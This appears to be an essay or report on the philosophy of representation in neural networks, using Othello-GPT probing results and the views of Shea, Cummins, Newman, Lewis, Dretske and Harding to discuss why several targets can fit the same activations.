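# What a Trained Network's Internal Structure Represents When Several Things Fit It

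## How one internal structure can fit several targets

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent. They often argue that if the activations vary in step with some domain, the network models that domain. Philosophers and neuroscientists have made the same argument about brains. But one pattern can match several domains at once, and then we can't tell from the match alone which of them the network models.

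Othello-GPT is a small, well-studied example. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. From its activations partway through a game, they recovered which squares held black discs and which held white ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead recovered from the same network which discs belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent. One can also treat the activations as a guide to the legal next moves, which the network goes on to predict, or as a summary of the moves played so far, which are its only input.

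*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the question as a choice between superficial statistics and an internal board that the network keeps up to date. This choice is incomplete because there are at least two versions of the board, and the network could instead represent the set of legal moves, which is neither a board nor a superficial statistic.

### Vehicles, targets and correspondences

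A vehicle is an internal state that represents something, such as a pattern of activation in a network or of firing in a brain. A target is the domain, or aspect of a domain, that one or more vehicles represent. In Othello-GPT the vehicles are patterns of activation, and it is an open question which of the four candidates above is their target.

What joins vehicles to a candidate target is a structural correspondence. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines it with a relation V among the vehicles and a relation H among items in the world. The correspondence holds if and only if some function f maps the vehicles onto the items and, for every pair of vehicles vᵢ and vⱼ,

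V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

A correspondence holds when a function f maps vehicles to items so that two vehicles stand in relation V exactly when their items stand in relation H. On a paper map, V might be "within 5 centimetres of" and H "within 5 kilometres of". The function may map two vehicles to the same item, which matters for Othello because different orders of play can lead to the same board. When f is one-to-one, the match works equally well in both directions and the correspondence is an isomorphism. Structural fit means only that a correspondence holds, whether or not the system uses it.

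The formula is a weak constraint, because the same activations and mapping can satisfy it for several different relations between cities. Suppose one unit in a network has activation 0.2 when the input is "Athens", 0.5 for "Berlin" and 0.9 for "Oslo". Let V be "is a higher activation than", and let f map each activation to the city that produced it. The formula then holds for every pair if H is "lies further north than", and also if H is "is colder on average than" or "comes later in an alphabetical list than".

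Requiring the correspondence to preserve more relations rules out some targets, but may still leave more than one. If the activations were 38, 52.5 and 60, and the correspondence had to preserve the gaps between them as well as their order, latitude would fit and the evenly spaced alphabetical list would not. But the angle at the equinox between the noon sun and the point directly overhead would fit just as exactly, because in degrees it equals latitude.

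If any relation counts, any set of vehicles can be made to match the structure of any equally large group of items. Shea illustrates this with macaques in a dominance hierarchy. We can pair each macaque with a different vehicle, then define V as the relation that one vehicle bears to another whenever the first one's macaque outranks the second one's. V matches the hierarchy by construction. Shea also shows that such a match can go unused. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and some relation among the calls is bound to match how high off the ground each predator is usually found. The monkeys have no use for that relation. They respond to each call by its sound, without comparing it to the others.

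### Othello and Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. Two black and two white discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's own. The discs in between flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

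In Othello, discs never leave the board, but they can change colour many times. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs all over the board. The rules and the list of moves so far determine exactly one board position.

Li and colleagues trained the network only to predict the next move, without giving it a picture of the board, the rules or a score. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start full). Nothing in the tokens indicates that C4 is next to D4. The network has 8 layers. For each move in the sequence, it holds a list of 512 numbers, which each layer updates using information from earlier moves.

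Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. Nanda and colleagues used the second version. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues trained without the games that opened on C4, which are about a quarter of all possible games.

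When play is random and every legal move is equally likely, the best possible prediction gives each legal move the same probability and all other moves zero. This prediction is the same for any two boards with the same legal moves, even if their discs are very different. The discs therefore affect the training score only by determining which moves are legal.

The readings are easiest to compare on a real position. Say Black opens on C4. This flips the white disc on D4, which now lies between the new disc and a black disc on E4. It is now White's turn.

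| Reading of the activations | Its value after Black opens on C4 |
|---|---|
| Black and white discs | Black on C4, D4, D5 and E4; white on E5 |
| Mine and yours, for the player to move | Mine on E5; yours on C4, D4, D5 and E4 |
| Legal next moves | C3, C5 and E3 |
| Digest of the moves | One disc placed, on C4, by the player who is not about to move |

To find out which of these a network's activations contain, researchers use probes, which are small models trained to read one chosen variable from the activations. They run the network on many games, pair the activations after each move with the true state of a square such as D4, train the probe on these pairs, and then score it on new games. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations; Li and colleagues also tried a more flexible kind. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network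 uses it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when a probe could read several different sets of states from the same activations, probing cannot show which set the network works with. A probe also tests only a variable that somebody thought of. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions, since black and white discs are the obvious thing to look for only to someone used to looking at the board.

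An intervention goes further by changing the activations to see how the output changes. Li and colleagues shifted the activations until their probe decoded a different disc on one square, then checked whether the network's predictions fit the altered board, which they mostly did. This is evidence that the activations affect the network's predictions, but it is weaker evidence about which target they represent. Changing a black disc to white also changes "mine" to "yours" or the reverse, and often changes which moves are legal, so a successful edit is consistent with more than one target.

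### Four relations between rival targets

Rival targets can stand in quite different relations to each other, and evidence that separates one pair may be useless for another.

An isomorphic copy is a separate domain with the same structure. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Closer study of the brain's structure will not rule out the asteroids, because every matched relation exists in both domains. The evidence has to come from outside the structure: what causes the activity, what the frog does with it, or what shaped the mechanism in the past. Williams relies on what the frog does, because the layout of a distant galaxy does not explain how a frog catches its food.

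Labelling discs as mine or yours is a recoding of labelling them black or white, which means it carries the same information in different variables, provided we know whose turn it is. Let c be the disc on a square (+1 for black, −1 for white, 0 for empty) and t be the turn (+1 for Black, −1 for White). The disc's owner from the mover's point of view is then m = t × c, with +1 for mine and −1 for yours. Since t × t = 1, we also have c = t × m, so anyone who knows t can convert either version to the other. Measuring information therefore cannot distinguish the two versions, but evidence about format might, by showing which one the activations hold in a form that later steps can use directly. A linear probe is one test of this, because a weighted sum cannot in general multiply c by t. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes read mine and yours far better than black and white.

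The further variable, whose turn it is, cannot always be read from the move number. Nanda and colleagues treat Black as the mover at odd moves and White at even ones, which works until a player passes. Garg (2026) notes in *How High Is 0.6?* that the input does not mark a pass, so from then on one has to work out the turn from the board.

The legal moves are a coarse-graining of the board, since different boards can have the same legal moves. When one empty square remains, for example, a great many arrangements of discs allow the same single move. Labelling each disc mine or yours is enough to determine the legal moves, whereas labelling it black or white also requires knowing whose turn it is. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) calls mine and yours the more natural description for this reason. Reading the legal moves from the activations is weak evidence that the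 network represents only those moves, because any network that represented the full board would pass the same test. A more useful test compares two positions with the same legal moves but different discs. If the network treats them alike wherever it could have told them apart, that supports the coarser target. Vafa and colleagues built their tests on comparisons of this kind and concluded in favor of the legal moves.

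The remaining candidate is the digest of the moves. A complete record of play is finer than the board, since it also preserves the order in which the discws were placed. A digest that ignores flips is a correlated proxy, meaning a different thing that usually varies with the board. Garg tested how well such a digest predicts the board. It records whether anyone has played on a square, which player did, and how many moves ago. Using only this digest, a simple model identified a square's state correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 46% by chance. On occupied squares, its accuracy was only 64%. The digest and the board differ when discs are flipped, so flips are where to look for evidence of which one the network represents.

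Sometimes two possible targets always match in normal play. Outside the four centre squares, a square is empty exactly when its token has not yet appeared in the record. Nanda and colleagues found that the activation direction for "empty" is nearly opposite to the trace that a played token leaves in the first layer (an average cosine similarity of −0.862, where −1 would be exactly opposite). They conclude that the direction encodes "not played", but it could as well be called "empty", since no legal game would prove either label wrong.

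Proxies are a more serious problem in language models. Williams describes work in which the activations for colour words modestly reflected the similarities between the colours. But the activations might instead reflect how people use the words, and match the colours only because usage does. To tell these apart, a researcher needs cases where similarity in usage doesn't match similarity in colour.

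### Whether a state represents, and what

Williams asks whether language models can represent anything and, if so, what. These questions need separate answers. *Understanding Structural Representations*, by Artiga, addresses the first and leaves theories of content aside. One of Artiga's cases is a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when ultrasound arrives, typically from a hunting bat. Philosophers dispute whether something so simple counts as a structural representation. Even if they agreed that it did, they would still have to decide whether the cell represents ultrasound or a bat.

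*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes this further problem as the search for a theory of content, which would explain what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The problem can remain even when people agree on everything the system does. Shea's standard example is a cell in a frog's eye that triggers a dart of the tongue towards a particular spot. The cell fires when a fly passes there, and also when an experimenter dangles a small black pellet. Its target could be a fly, a small black thing, a flying nutritious object, or a pattern of light on the retina. Target indeterminacy means that the facts considered so far favour no single candidate. New facts can rule some candidates out. Shea adds the frog's evolutionary history, which excludes the small black thing because an object's size and colour did not nourish frogs. A fly and a flying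 nutritious object both remain candidates.

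## The view that structure alone fixes content

Shea used the frog's evolutionary history to narrow down what its cell represents. Some philosophers think such history is unnecessary for a system with more internal structure than a single cell. On their view, a set of vehicles represents a domain if relations among the vehicles match relations in the domain, regardless of where the vehicles came from or what the system does with them. A paper map that matches the streets of Oslo would represent those streets even if nobody had surveyed them or ever used the map.

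This view is appealing partly because a match in structure explains why representations are useful. Someone can learn about distances in a city by measuring them on a map because the structures of the map and the city match, regardless of who drew the map.

### Reasons to rely on structure

In *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, O'Brien and Opie (2004) defend a view of this kind for minds. A central aim is to explain how a state's content (what it represents) can affect behaviour. If content depended on past causes, two brains with the same wiring and activity but different histories could differ in content and still behave identically. Relations among internal states, by contrast, are present in the brain now and affect what it does next. O'Brien concludes that a theory based on resemblance seems mandatory to explain why mental content matters.

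This is a good reason to care about internal structure, but it doesn't favour one matching domain over another. The patterns in the brain of Williams's frog drive its tongue the same way whether we pair them with distant asteroids or with places around the frog.

A different argument concerns language models. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes inferential semantics, the relations between expressions (a car is a vehicle), from referential semantics, the links between expressions and things. It is easy to see how a model could learn the inferential kind from text. In papers from 2022 and 2023, Søgaard argued that structure can supply the referential kind too. People tend to use words together when the things those words refer to occur together, as with "mountain", "trail" and "camping". A model that gives such words similar internal vectors (lists of numbers)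 may therefore arrange its words much as the things are arranged in the world.

Søgaard's main evidence is that researchers can line up the word vectors of two languages to extract a bilingual dictionary, without giving the computer any translations to start from. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only inferential semantics. That doesn't seem to follow, because if English and French speakers draw similar inferences, two purely inferential structures could be similar enough to line up. Søgaard calls the result "weak" referential semantics because it links the model's vectors to other representations of the world, not to the world itself.

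### Cummins on content and target

The philosopher Robert Cummins developed a detailed version of the view in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996). In *Structural Semantics*, Johnson (2002) states its central claim that one structure represents another if and only if the two are isomorphic. On this view, the parts of a structure get their content from the whole, so a cross on a town map stands for a particular church only because the whole map matches the town.

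Cummins wanted to explain error. If a thought represented whatever caused it, then an oak that looked like an elm on a dark night would cause a thought about an oak, and there would be no error. Cummins therefore separates a vehicle's content, which is whatever the vehicle is isomorphic to, from what the system needs the vehicle to represent on that occasion. He calls the second the "target", but this report has used that word more broadly, so it uses "intended target" for his narrower sense. An error is a mismatch between content and intended target.

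Millikan's *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* describes Cummins's main example, a chess program that builds an internal structure isomorphic to some position on the board. The part of the program that builds the structure has the function of representing the current position, so that position is the intended target. If the structure matches the position two moves ago, its content is that older position, and the program is wrong about the current one. The same structure would be correct in a part of the program that kept a record of past positions. Cummins therefore assigns the function to the mechanism that produces the structure, not to the structure itself.

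Having a function doesn't guarantee accuracy, and accuracy doesn't always help. Cummins points out that a field mouse that often mistakes crows for hawks may do better than one with a slower, more accurate system, because mistaking a hawk for a crow is much worse.

A vehicle can be isomorphic to several things, or to one thing in several ways. Cummins imagines a toy car that finds its way through a maze by following a slit in a card. Each left bend in the slit makes the car turn left. If we put the card in upside down, those bends make the car turn right, and it gets lost. But each way of inserting the card has a valid isomorphism, which pairs left bends with left turns in one case and with right turns in the other. Cummins accepts that content "is never unique" but argues that this does no harm, because to explain why the car succeeds, we only need the intended target to be among the things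 the card represents.

Johnson replies that we can't compare content with an intended target unless we can say what the content is. When the card is upside down, for example, the maze is still among its contents, so Cummins has to say that the card represents the maze correctly and the car uses it wrongly. Millikan finds it odd that content should depend on what a mechanism is for but not on how that mechanism reads the representational vehicle.

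Millikan also objects that a physical object isn't isomorphic to anything until we say which of its parts and relations count. With the right choice, the chess program's internal structure could match any position. Millikan's remedy is to look at the whole scheme to which a vehicle belongs. When a honeybee dances to direct others to nectar, turning the dance by 20 degrees corresponds to turning the direction of the nectar by 20 degrees. This rule relates all possible dances to all possible directions, and it is the rule that other bees evolved to follow, so the dance's content depends on evolutionary history as well as structure.

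Cummins thinks the intended target depends on more than structure. If Othello-GPT's activations are isomorphic to two descriptions of the board, he would count both as content, and the function of whatever produces the activations would determine which is the intended target.

### Newman's argument

The formal limit on what structure can fix comes from a debate about physics. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman's reply, *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), showed that any collection of things has relations with a given structure, as long as it has the right number of members.

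Suppose a network has four activation patterns, a, b, c and d, arranged like the corners of a square. Let V be the relation "is next to", which holds between a and b, b and c, c and d, and d and a, but not between diagonal pairs. The four seasons are a natural candidate for what the patterns represent, with H as the relation "comes just before or just after". Now take four objects from a desk: a cup, a key, a pen and a coin.

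1. Choose any one-to-one map g from the patterns to the objects.
2. Define a new relation H\* that holds between two objects exactly when g pairs them with neighbouring patterns.
3. V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H\*(g(vᵢ), g(vⱼ)) now holds for every pair of patterns, because we defined H\* to make it hold.

The patterns are now isomorphic to the things on the desk. Shea's macaque example also relied on an invented relation, but among the vehicles rather than the things represented.

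The trick also works if we agree in advance that the patterns represent seasons. We could map a to spring, b to autumn, c to summer and d to winter, and define a relation that makes spring and autumn neighbours. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, stress that the real difficulty for Russell is that structure doesn't determine which relation we mean, even when we know which things we are talking about. Newman concludes that if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, then all we know about the world, beyond what follows from its existence, is how many things it contains.

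### The argument from symmetry

Suppose we rule out invented relations and insist on the seasons and their real order. There can still be several mappings, because the target may have automorphisms, which are isomorphisms from a structure to itself. Let f be the mapping we started with and let p move each season on to the next one. Neighbouring seasons remain neighbours under p, so

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)) ↔ H(p(f(vᵢ)), p(f(vⱼ))).

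If f fits, then f followed by p fits exactly as well.

| Pattern | f | f followed by p | Newman's g |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Spring | Summer | Cup |
| b | Summer | Autumn | Key |
| c | Autumn | Winter | Pen |
| d | Winter | Spring | Coin |

There are 24 one-to-one maps from the four patterns to the four seasons. Eight of them preserve the neighbour relation, since we can start at any season and go round the year in either direction. Under all eight, the patterns represent the seasons, but the maps differ in which pattern stands for spring.

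Together, the two arguments show that structure alone fixes content at most up to isomorphism. Isomorphic domains have no structural difference, so a theory based only on structure must treat them alike. It must also treat two mappings alike if they differ by a symmetry.

Structure still limits what a network can represent, once we settle which relations count. For example, four patterns in a ring can't match four things in a row or five things in a ring.

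The words "at most" matter because many theories require less than isomorphism. Shea's definition lets several vehicles map to the same item. If we map a and c to "mild season" and b and d to "extreme season", and let H be "is a different kind from", the formula still holds for every pair. The four patterns then fit a two-item domain, which is a coarse-graining of the seasons and isn't isomorphic to them.

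### Allowing only natural relations

The relation among the things on the desk seems illegitimate, since the cup and the key stand in it only because we said so. In "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), the philosopher David Lewis offered a principled way to exclude such cases. He argued that some properties and relations are more natural than others, in that they mark real similarities and differences in the world. He said that when several interpretations of our words fit equally well, the correct one assigns them the more natural meanings. Lewis was writing about language, but we could apply the same rule to activations.

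Newman had already considered a simpler form of this reply, which excludes only "fictitious" relations that amount to a list of pairs. His counterexample is a relation among the four letters a, α, β and γ that holds between a and each of the other three, but between no others. "Belongs to a different alphabet from" is a real relation that holds between exactly those pairs, even though they look like a mere list. Demopoulos and Friedman show that the point is general. We can pair any four objects with these letters, and "is paired with a letter from a different alphabet than the other's" is then a real relation among the objects.

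So the reply needs a ranking of relations, as Lewis proposes, and not just a ban on lists. Newman thought it absurd to treat the importance of a relation as a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, but Lewis accepts an objective ranking. If Lewis is right, we can dismiss the desk and most other invented copies.

But some isomorphic copies involve relations that are just as natural as the original's. Frigg (2006), in *Scientific Representation and the Semantic View of Theories*, points out that a pendulum and certain electric circuits have the same structure. A model of the pendulum is therefore also isomorphic to those circuits, although it represents only the pendulum. Requiring natural relations doesn't rule out Williams's asteroids either, because distance between asteroids is as natural as distance between flies. It also doesn't resolve the ambiguity created by symmetries, since all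 eight maps to the seasons use the same relation.

Naturalness does little to rule out the other kinds of rival. A correlated proxy can be natural, as latitude and average temperature both are. A coarse-graining is not less natural just because it makes fewer distinctions. For recodings, ranking by naturalness may even favour the wrong candidate. The colour of a disc seems more natural than whether it belongs to the player about to move, but the probe results for Othello-GPT favour "mine" and "yours", and a ranking made without reference to the network can't reflect that evidence.

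Søgaard gives a related answer to Newman, with three points about language models. The first is that the relation among the vehicles is fixed in advance, because researchers compare vectors by cosine similarity. This blocks Shea's trick but not Newman's argument, which relies on an invented relation in the target. The second is that language models match the world only by homomorphisms, which are looser than isomorphisms, and so avoid the problems of isomorphism. But every isomorphism is also a homomorphism, so the looser standard allows more rivals. The third is that the relations in the target must be ones we can interpret, such as distance in space or time. This excludes the desk, for much the same reason as Lewis's proposal does, but it leaves any rival whose relations we can also interpret.

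### Requiring a rich, asymmetric structure

The seasons had eight mappings because the mapping had to preserve only one relation. Suppose the patterns also differ in overall strength, and stronger patterns have to match warmer seasons. If no two seasons are equally warm, at most one of the eight mappings still fits.

There is at most one isomorphism from the vehicles to any asymmetric target, meaning a target whose only automorphism leaves everything where it is. If f and g are both isomorphisms from the vehicles to such a target, then undoing f and applying g maps the target to itself and preserves its relations, so the combined mapping is an automorphism. It must therefore leave everything where it is, which makes f and g the same mapping.

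In a thought experiment from Søgaard's earlier work, a radio with a one-pixel camera learns from talk shows which colour words people use in similar ways. Nobody tells it which word goes with which colour. If its arrangement of the words matches the camera's arrangement of the colours, the radio can work out the pairing. The exception is when the words all lie at equal distances from each other on a sphere, because swapping any two words would then leave the structure unchanged.

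The radio example shows how a rich structure can pick out the right mapping into the camera's colours. That problem is easier than ours, because the thought experiment has already chosen the target. In Søgaard's real cases, language models' vectors can line up with the vectors of another language, representations of images and recordings of brain activity. As these alignments improve, more domains fit the same vectors.

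Newman's argument explains why a richer structure can't close this gap. Step 2 copies one relation to a new domain, and we can repeat it for a thousand. A rich structure therefore has isomorphic copies just as a simple one does, although we are less likely to come across a copy of a rich one by accident. Similarly, a rich structure can still be recoded, because if we know whose turn it is, we can translate any relation between boards described in black and white into a relation between boards described as mine and yours.

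Rich structure is much better at ruling out correlated proxies. If a proxy's structure differs from the target's, we can rule it out by requiring the map to preserve the relations that differ. The gaps between activations ruled out alphabetical order this way in the example with Athens, Berlin and Oslo.

Richness rules out coarse-grainings only if we require the map to preserve every distinction among the vehicles. That requirement excludes the legal moves when the activations also distinguish boards that allow the same moves. But it can exclude too much. If Othello-GPT's activations also keep some trace of the order of play, two games that reach the same board would have different activations, so the board would fail the requirement too.

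Real matches are also only approximate, so a target doesn't need perfect symmetry to leave the mapping unclear. If swapping two items makes the fit only slightly worse, noise could hide which mapping is better. Alignment experiments can test whether actual structures are asymmetric enough to single out one mapping. The Othello board, for example, has symmetries.

### Accepting abstract content

A defender of structure could instead give up on choosing between isomorphic domains. The four patterns would then represent only four items in a ring, which is what the seasons and the things on the desk have in common. Isomorphic domains would no longer be competing candidates for what the patterns represent, because they share this abstract content. The defender also wouldn't have to say which pattern stands for spring, since no pattern would stand for any particular season.

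Recodings also count as a single candidate if we include every relation that we can translate from one description to the other. Coarse-grainings remain separate candidates, because a domain with two items has a different abstract structure from one with four. Correlated proxies also remain separate, unless they happen to have exactly the target's structure.

The drawback is that such content carries very little information about the world. The patterns couldn't misrepresent the weather, because they wouldn't represent it at all. If we read the content as a claim that some four things in the world stand in some relation that forms a ring, then by Newman's argument it is true of any four things. Frigg adds that a structural description applies to a real system only if some more concrete description does, just as nobody can travel without walking, taking a train or moving in some other specific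 way. We therefore can't tell from a purely structural account of Othello-GPT whether the network represents discs on a board or something else with the same structure.

Philosophers who want more specific content have usually added something to structure. In *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, Collins (2009) proposes that a state's causal history determines which thing it is about, and structure determines what it represents that thing as being like. Søgaard now also favours a mixed view, in which a model's internal structure is the natural way to fix what colour words refer to, but what proper names refer to depends more on how people have passed them on.

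## The view that causes and information fix the target

Mixed views such as Collins's tie a structure to one domain through what its parts respond to. Responding to something can be defined as carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about temperature. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020) explain in *Structural and indicator representations* that the philosopher Fred Dretske typically said a vehicle R indicates a condition C if and only if Pr(C | R) = 1, so that C is certain whenever R occurs. Goldstein and Levinstein write in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that other philosophers require only that R make C more probable.

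A stricter theory requires C to cause R. The difference matters when two things vary together. In a sealed tank of gas, temperature and pressure rise together. A metal strip that bends as it warms therefore carries information about both, though only the temperature makes it bend.

### How links to the world anchor a structure

Suppose readings from a weather station cause the four activation patterns in the ring, with a occurring in spring, b in summer, c in autumn and d in winter. We can no longer choose the mapping f, because f(v) is the season that produces v. Eight mappings preserved the ring of seasons, and this rule selects one of them.

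On this view, the structure can be wrong. If training had placed the patterns around the ring in the order a, c, b, d, the network would represent spring as next to autumn. On the purely structural view, this would not be an error, because we could have chosen another mapping under which the ring still matched the seasons.

Requiring a causal or informational link to the target also rules out isomorphic copies, however exact the match. Moving one of Williams's asteroids would change nothing in the frog's brain, and nobody could learn where the asteroids are by recording from it. Newman's argument no longer applies for the same reason, because we can pair pattern a with a cup, but the cup doesn't make the pattern occur. Dretske's formula doesn't exclude the asteroids by itself, because if they never move, the probability that they have their present layout is 1 whatever the frog's brain is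 doing. To exclude them, we have to require that the vehicle raise the probability of its target, or that some law or cause connect the two.

Tying each activation to an item doesn't settle which relation between the items the structure represents. The activations for Athens, Berlin and Oslo are tied to those cities because the cities' names produced them, but their order still matches both latitude and how cold the cities are on average. Asking whether the order would change if Oslo became warmer than Athens might exclude temperature, but it couldn't exclude the angle of the noon sun, which changes whenever latitude does.

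### The disjunction problem

If the cell in the frog's eye represents whatever makes it fire, then it represents "fly or pellet", since an experimenter's pellet sets it off too. A frog that snaps at a pellet then makes no mistake, because a fly or a pellet was there. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It is serious because, as Millière and Buckner (2026) argue in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the capacity for error distinguishes a representation from a mere effect of some cause.

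Measuring information more carefully makes the target harder to fix. Suppose flies cause 95 of every 100 firings and pellets cause the other 5. Then Pr(fly | firing) is 0.95, but Pr(fly or pellet | firing) is 1. Adding an alternative can never lower the probability, so a rule that picks the most reliably indicated condition will never pick a narrower condition over a broader one that includes it. Given a firing, the pattern of light on the frog's retina is also at least as probable as a fly, because a fly or pellet can affect the cell only by producing that pattern.

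Dretske counted only what the cell indicated when natural selection connected it to the frog's tongue, so a later response to a pellet is an error. But if nearly every small dark moving thing in the frog's pond was a fly during that period, the cell indicated flies and small dark moving things equally well. Shea chose between the two by asking what nourished frogs, which is not a question about information.

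Nirshberg and Shapiro show that the disjunction problem also arises for structures. A map of Madison, Wisconsin, might also match the streets of another city, Waterbury. The less detail the map has, the more places it will match, perhaps including an amusement park or the floor plan of an office. The surveyors' measurements tie the map to Madison, so the mixed view can exclude Waterbury. But the anchors can have the same problem. Suppose pattern a occurs in spring and during warm spells in January. The ring places a next to summer, which is correct if a represents spring but partly wrong if it represents "spring or a warm spell". We can't say whether the structure is accurate until we have solved the disjunction problem for its parts.

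### Are structures more determinate than indicators?

Nirshberg and Shapiro use "indicator" for a vehicle that, like the frog's cell, simply correlates with something. Defenders of structural representation had claimed that structures have two advantages over indicators: their content helps to explain behaviour, and it is more determinate. Nirshberg and Shapiro reject both claims.

O'Brien had argued that the link between the frog's cell and flies cannot explain what the frog does. If we stimulate the cell when no fly is present, the tongue still darts out. But the same is true of O'Brien's own example of a structural representation, the strip in a thermostat, which is made of two bonded metals and curves as the temperature changes. If we glue the strip so that it no longer responds to temperature, its curve still controls the furnace. In both cases, the correspondence with the world explains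 why the behaviour succeeds but not why it happens.

Nirshberg and Shapiro pose a dilemma about determinacy. A defender of structure could accept, as Cummins does, that a structure represents everything it matches. Its content is then indeterminate, and it is hard to see what the strip's representing temperature could explain if it equally represents pressure. Or the defender could say that something else narrows the content down. O'Brien says that a system's behavioral dispositions anchor its vehicles to one domain. Nirshberg and Shapiro agree that use can do this. The same strip would not control a room's temperature if it were installed in a washing machine. But Dretske had already appealed to use to settle what the frog's cell represents.

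They go further and argue that indicators are very simple structures. Imagine a scale whose spring stretches by 1 centimetre for each whole gram of weight and ignores fractions. A second spring responds only to every 2 grams, a third to every 4, and so on, until the last does nothing below 100 kilograms. That last spring is an on-off switch, but there is no point in the series where the springs stop matching weight and start merely indicating it. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, had also argued that the two kinds of representation don't differ.

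Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, who defend structural representation, argue that an indicator doesn't need to mirror relations between temperatures. They imagine a thermostat in which the strip's shape at 33° is more like its shape at 17° than its shape at 34°. The device can still work if someone wires it to respond correctly to each shape. Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that the resemblance is still there for anyone who knows how the system reads the shapes. A 4-by-4 grid of cells that depicts a square would carry the same information if the cells were in a single row.

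This reply seems to allow too much, because with a suitable key any set of states resembles any domain of the same size. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski are right that some systems use relations among their vehicles and others don't, but we can't tell from that difference which of several matching domains a system represents. So the parity argument mostly holds. The main qualification is that more detailed structures fit fewer things. A street map fits fewer places than a rough sketch does, and an on-off switch has less detail than either.

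### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests for language models. Harding proposes that a network's activations represent a property Z if they meet three criteria:

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about Z.
2. **Use.** The network uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about Z.

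Researchers test for information with a probe. The information that activations h carry about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z before we see the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a probe with a low loss guarantees that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information.

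We can test whether a language model uses information by editing its activations. After "The man with the children", the model should rate "is" as more likely than "are". We edit the activations so that probes classify the subject as singular with less confidence, while the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same. If the model uses the subject's number to choose the verb, the edit should make "is" less likely relative to "are". A switch to "was" wouldn't count, because "was" is also singular.

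Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which the language model BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. We could test this by shifting BERT's activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, it had probably misrepresented the word.

The requirement to leave other properties alone is the one that matters for choosing between rival targets. When the rivals are correlated proxies, researchers can look for inputs where the correlation fails. When they are recodings of each other, the requirement can't be fully met. For example, an edit that changes a disc's owner must also change its colour or whose turn it is. Harding accepts that when we can't change either of two properties without disturbing the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate"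 which one the activations represent.

One way to avoid this problem is to count only probes that could plausibly resemble the way later layers read the activations, as Harding does. If only linear probes qualify, and none of them decodes colour well, then colour fails the information test and is no longer a rival. Ruling out colour this way depends on an assumption about how later layers read the activations.

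The misrepresentation test can't decide between properties that fit equally well, because a researcher has to choose Z before applying it. Suppose Othello-GPT predicts an illegal move and editing one disc fixes the mistake. One researcher could say the edit corrected the disc's owner, and another could say it corrected the disc's colour. Millière and Buckner argue more generally that probes and interventions don't establish what would make a state correct. Harding also says the three criteria do little to make content determinate.

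### How text could link vectors to the world

A language model trained only on text never encounters the things the text describes. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how its vectors could still be about those things. They compare the model to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each unfamiliar word is defined only by more unfamiliar words.

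Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions for a state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The first condition is easy to meet. People write about rain partly because it rains, so patterns in their writing carry information about rain, and a model trained on the writing can pick it up. In a later blog post on their paper, they compare this to how people learn about quarks and ancient cities from books.

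The second condition is harder to meet, because a model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and its success at that depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training can add functions that involve the world. Suppose judges prefer the more truthful of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give such answers. Training then favours internal states because they track facts, even if the model still makes mistakes. They argue more tentatively that next-token prediction can have the same effect. People can state any one fact in many ways, so tracking the fact can be more efficient than memorizing the sentences.

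The choice between rival targets depends entirely on the second condition. A text-trained model gets all its information about rain from sentences about rain, so its states carry information about both. Harding notes that even if we knew that language models can represent the world, we would still need to find out which features of it they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves suggest in the blog post that a model's contents might be "alien" and not match human concepts.

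### Othello-GPT

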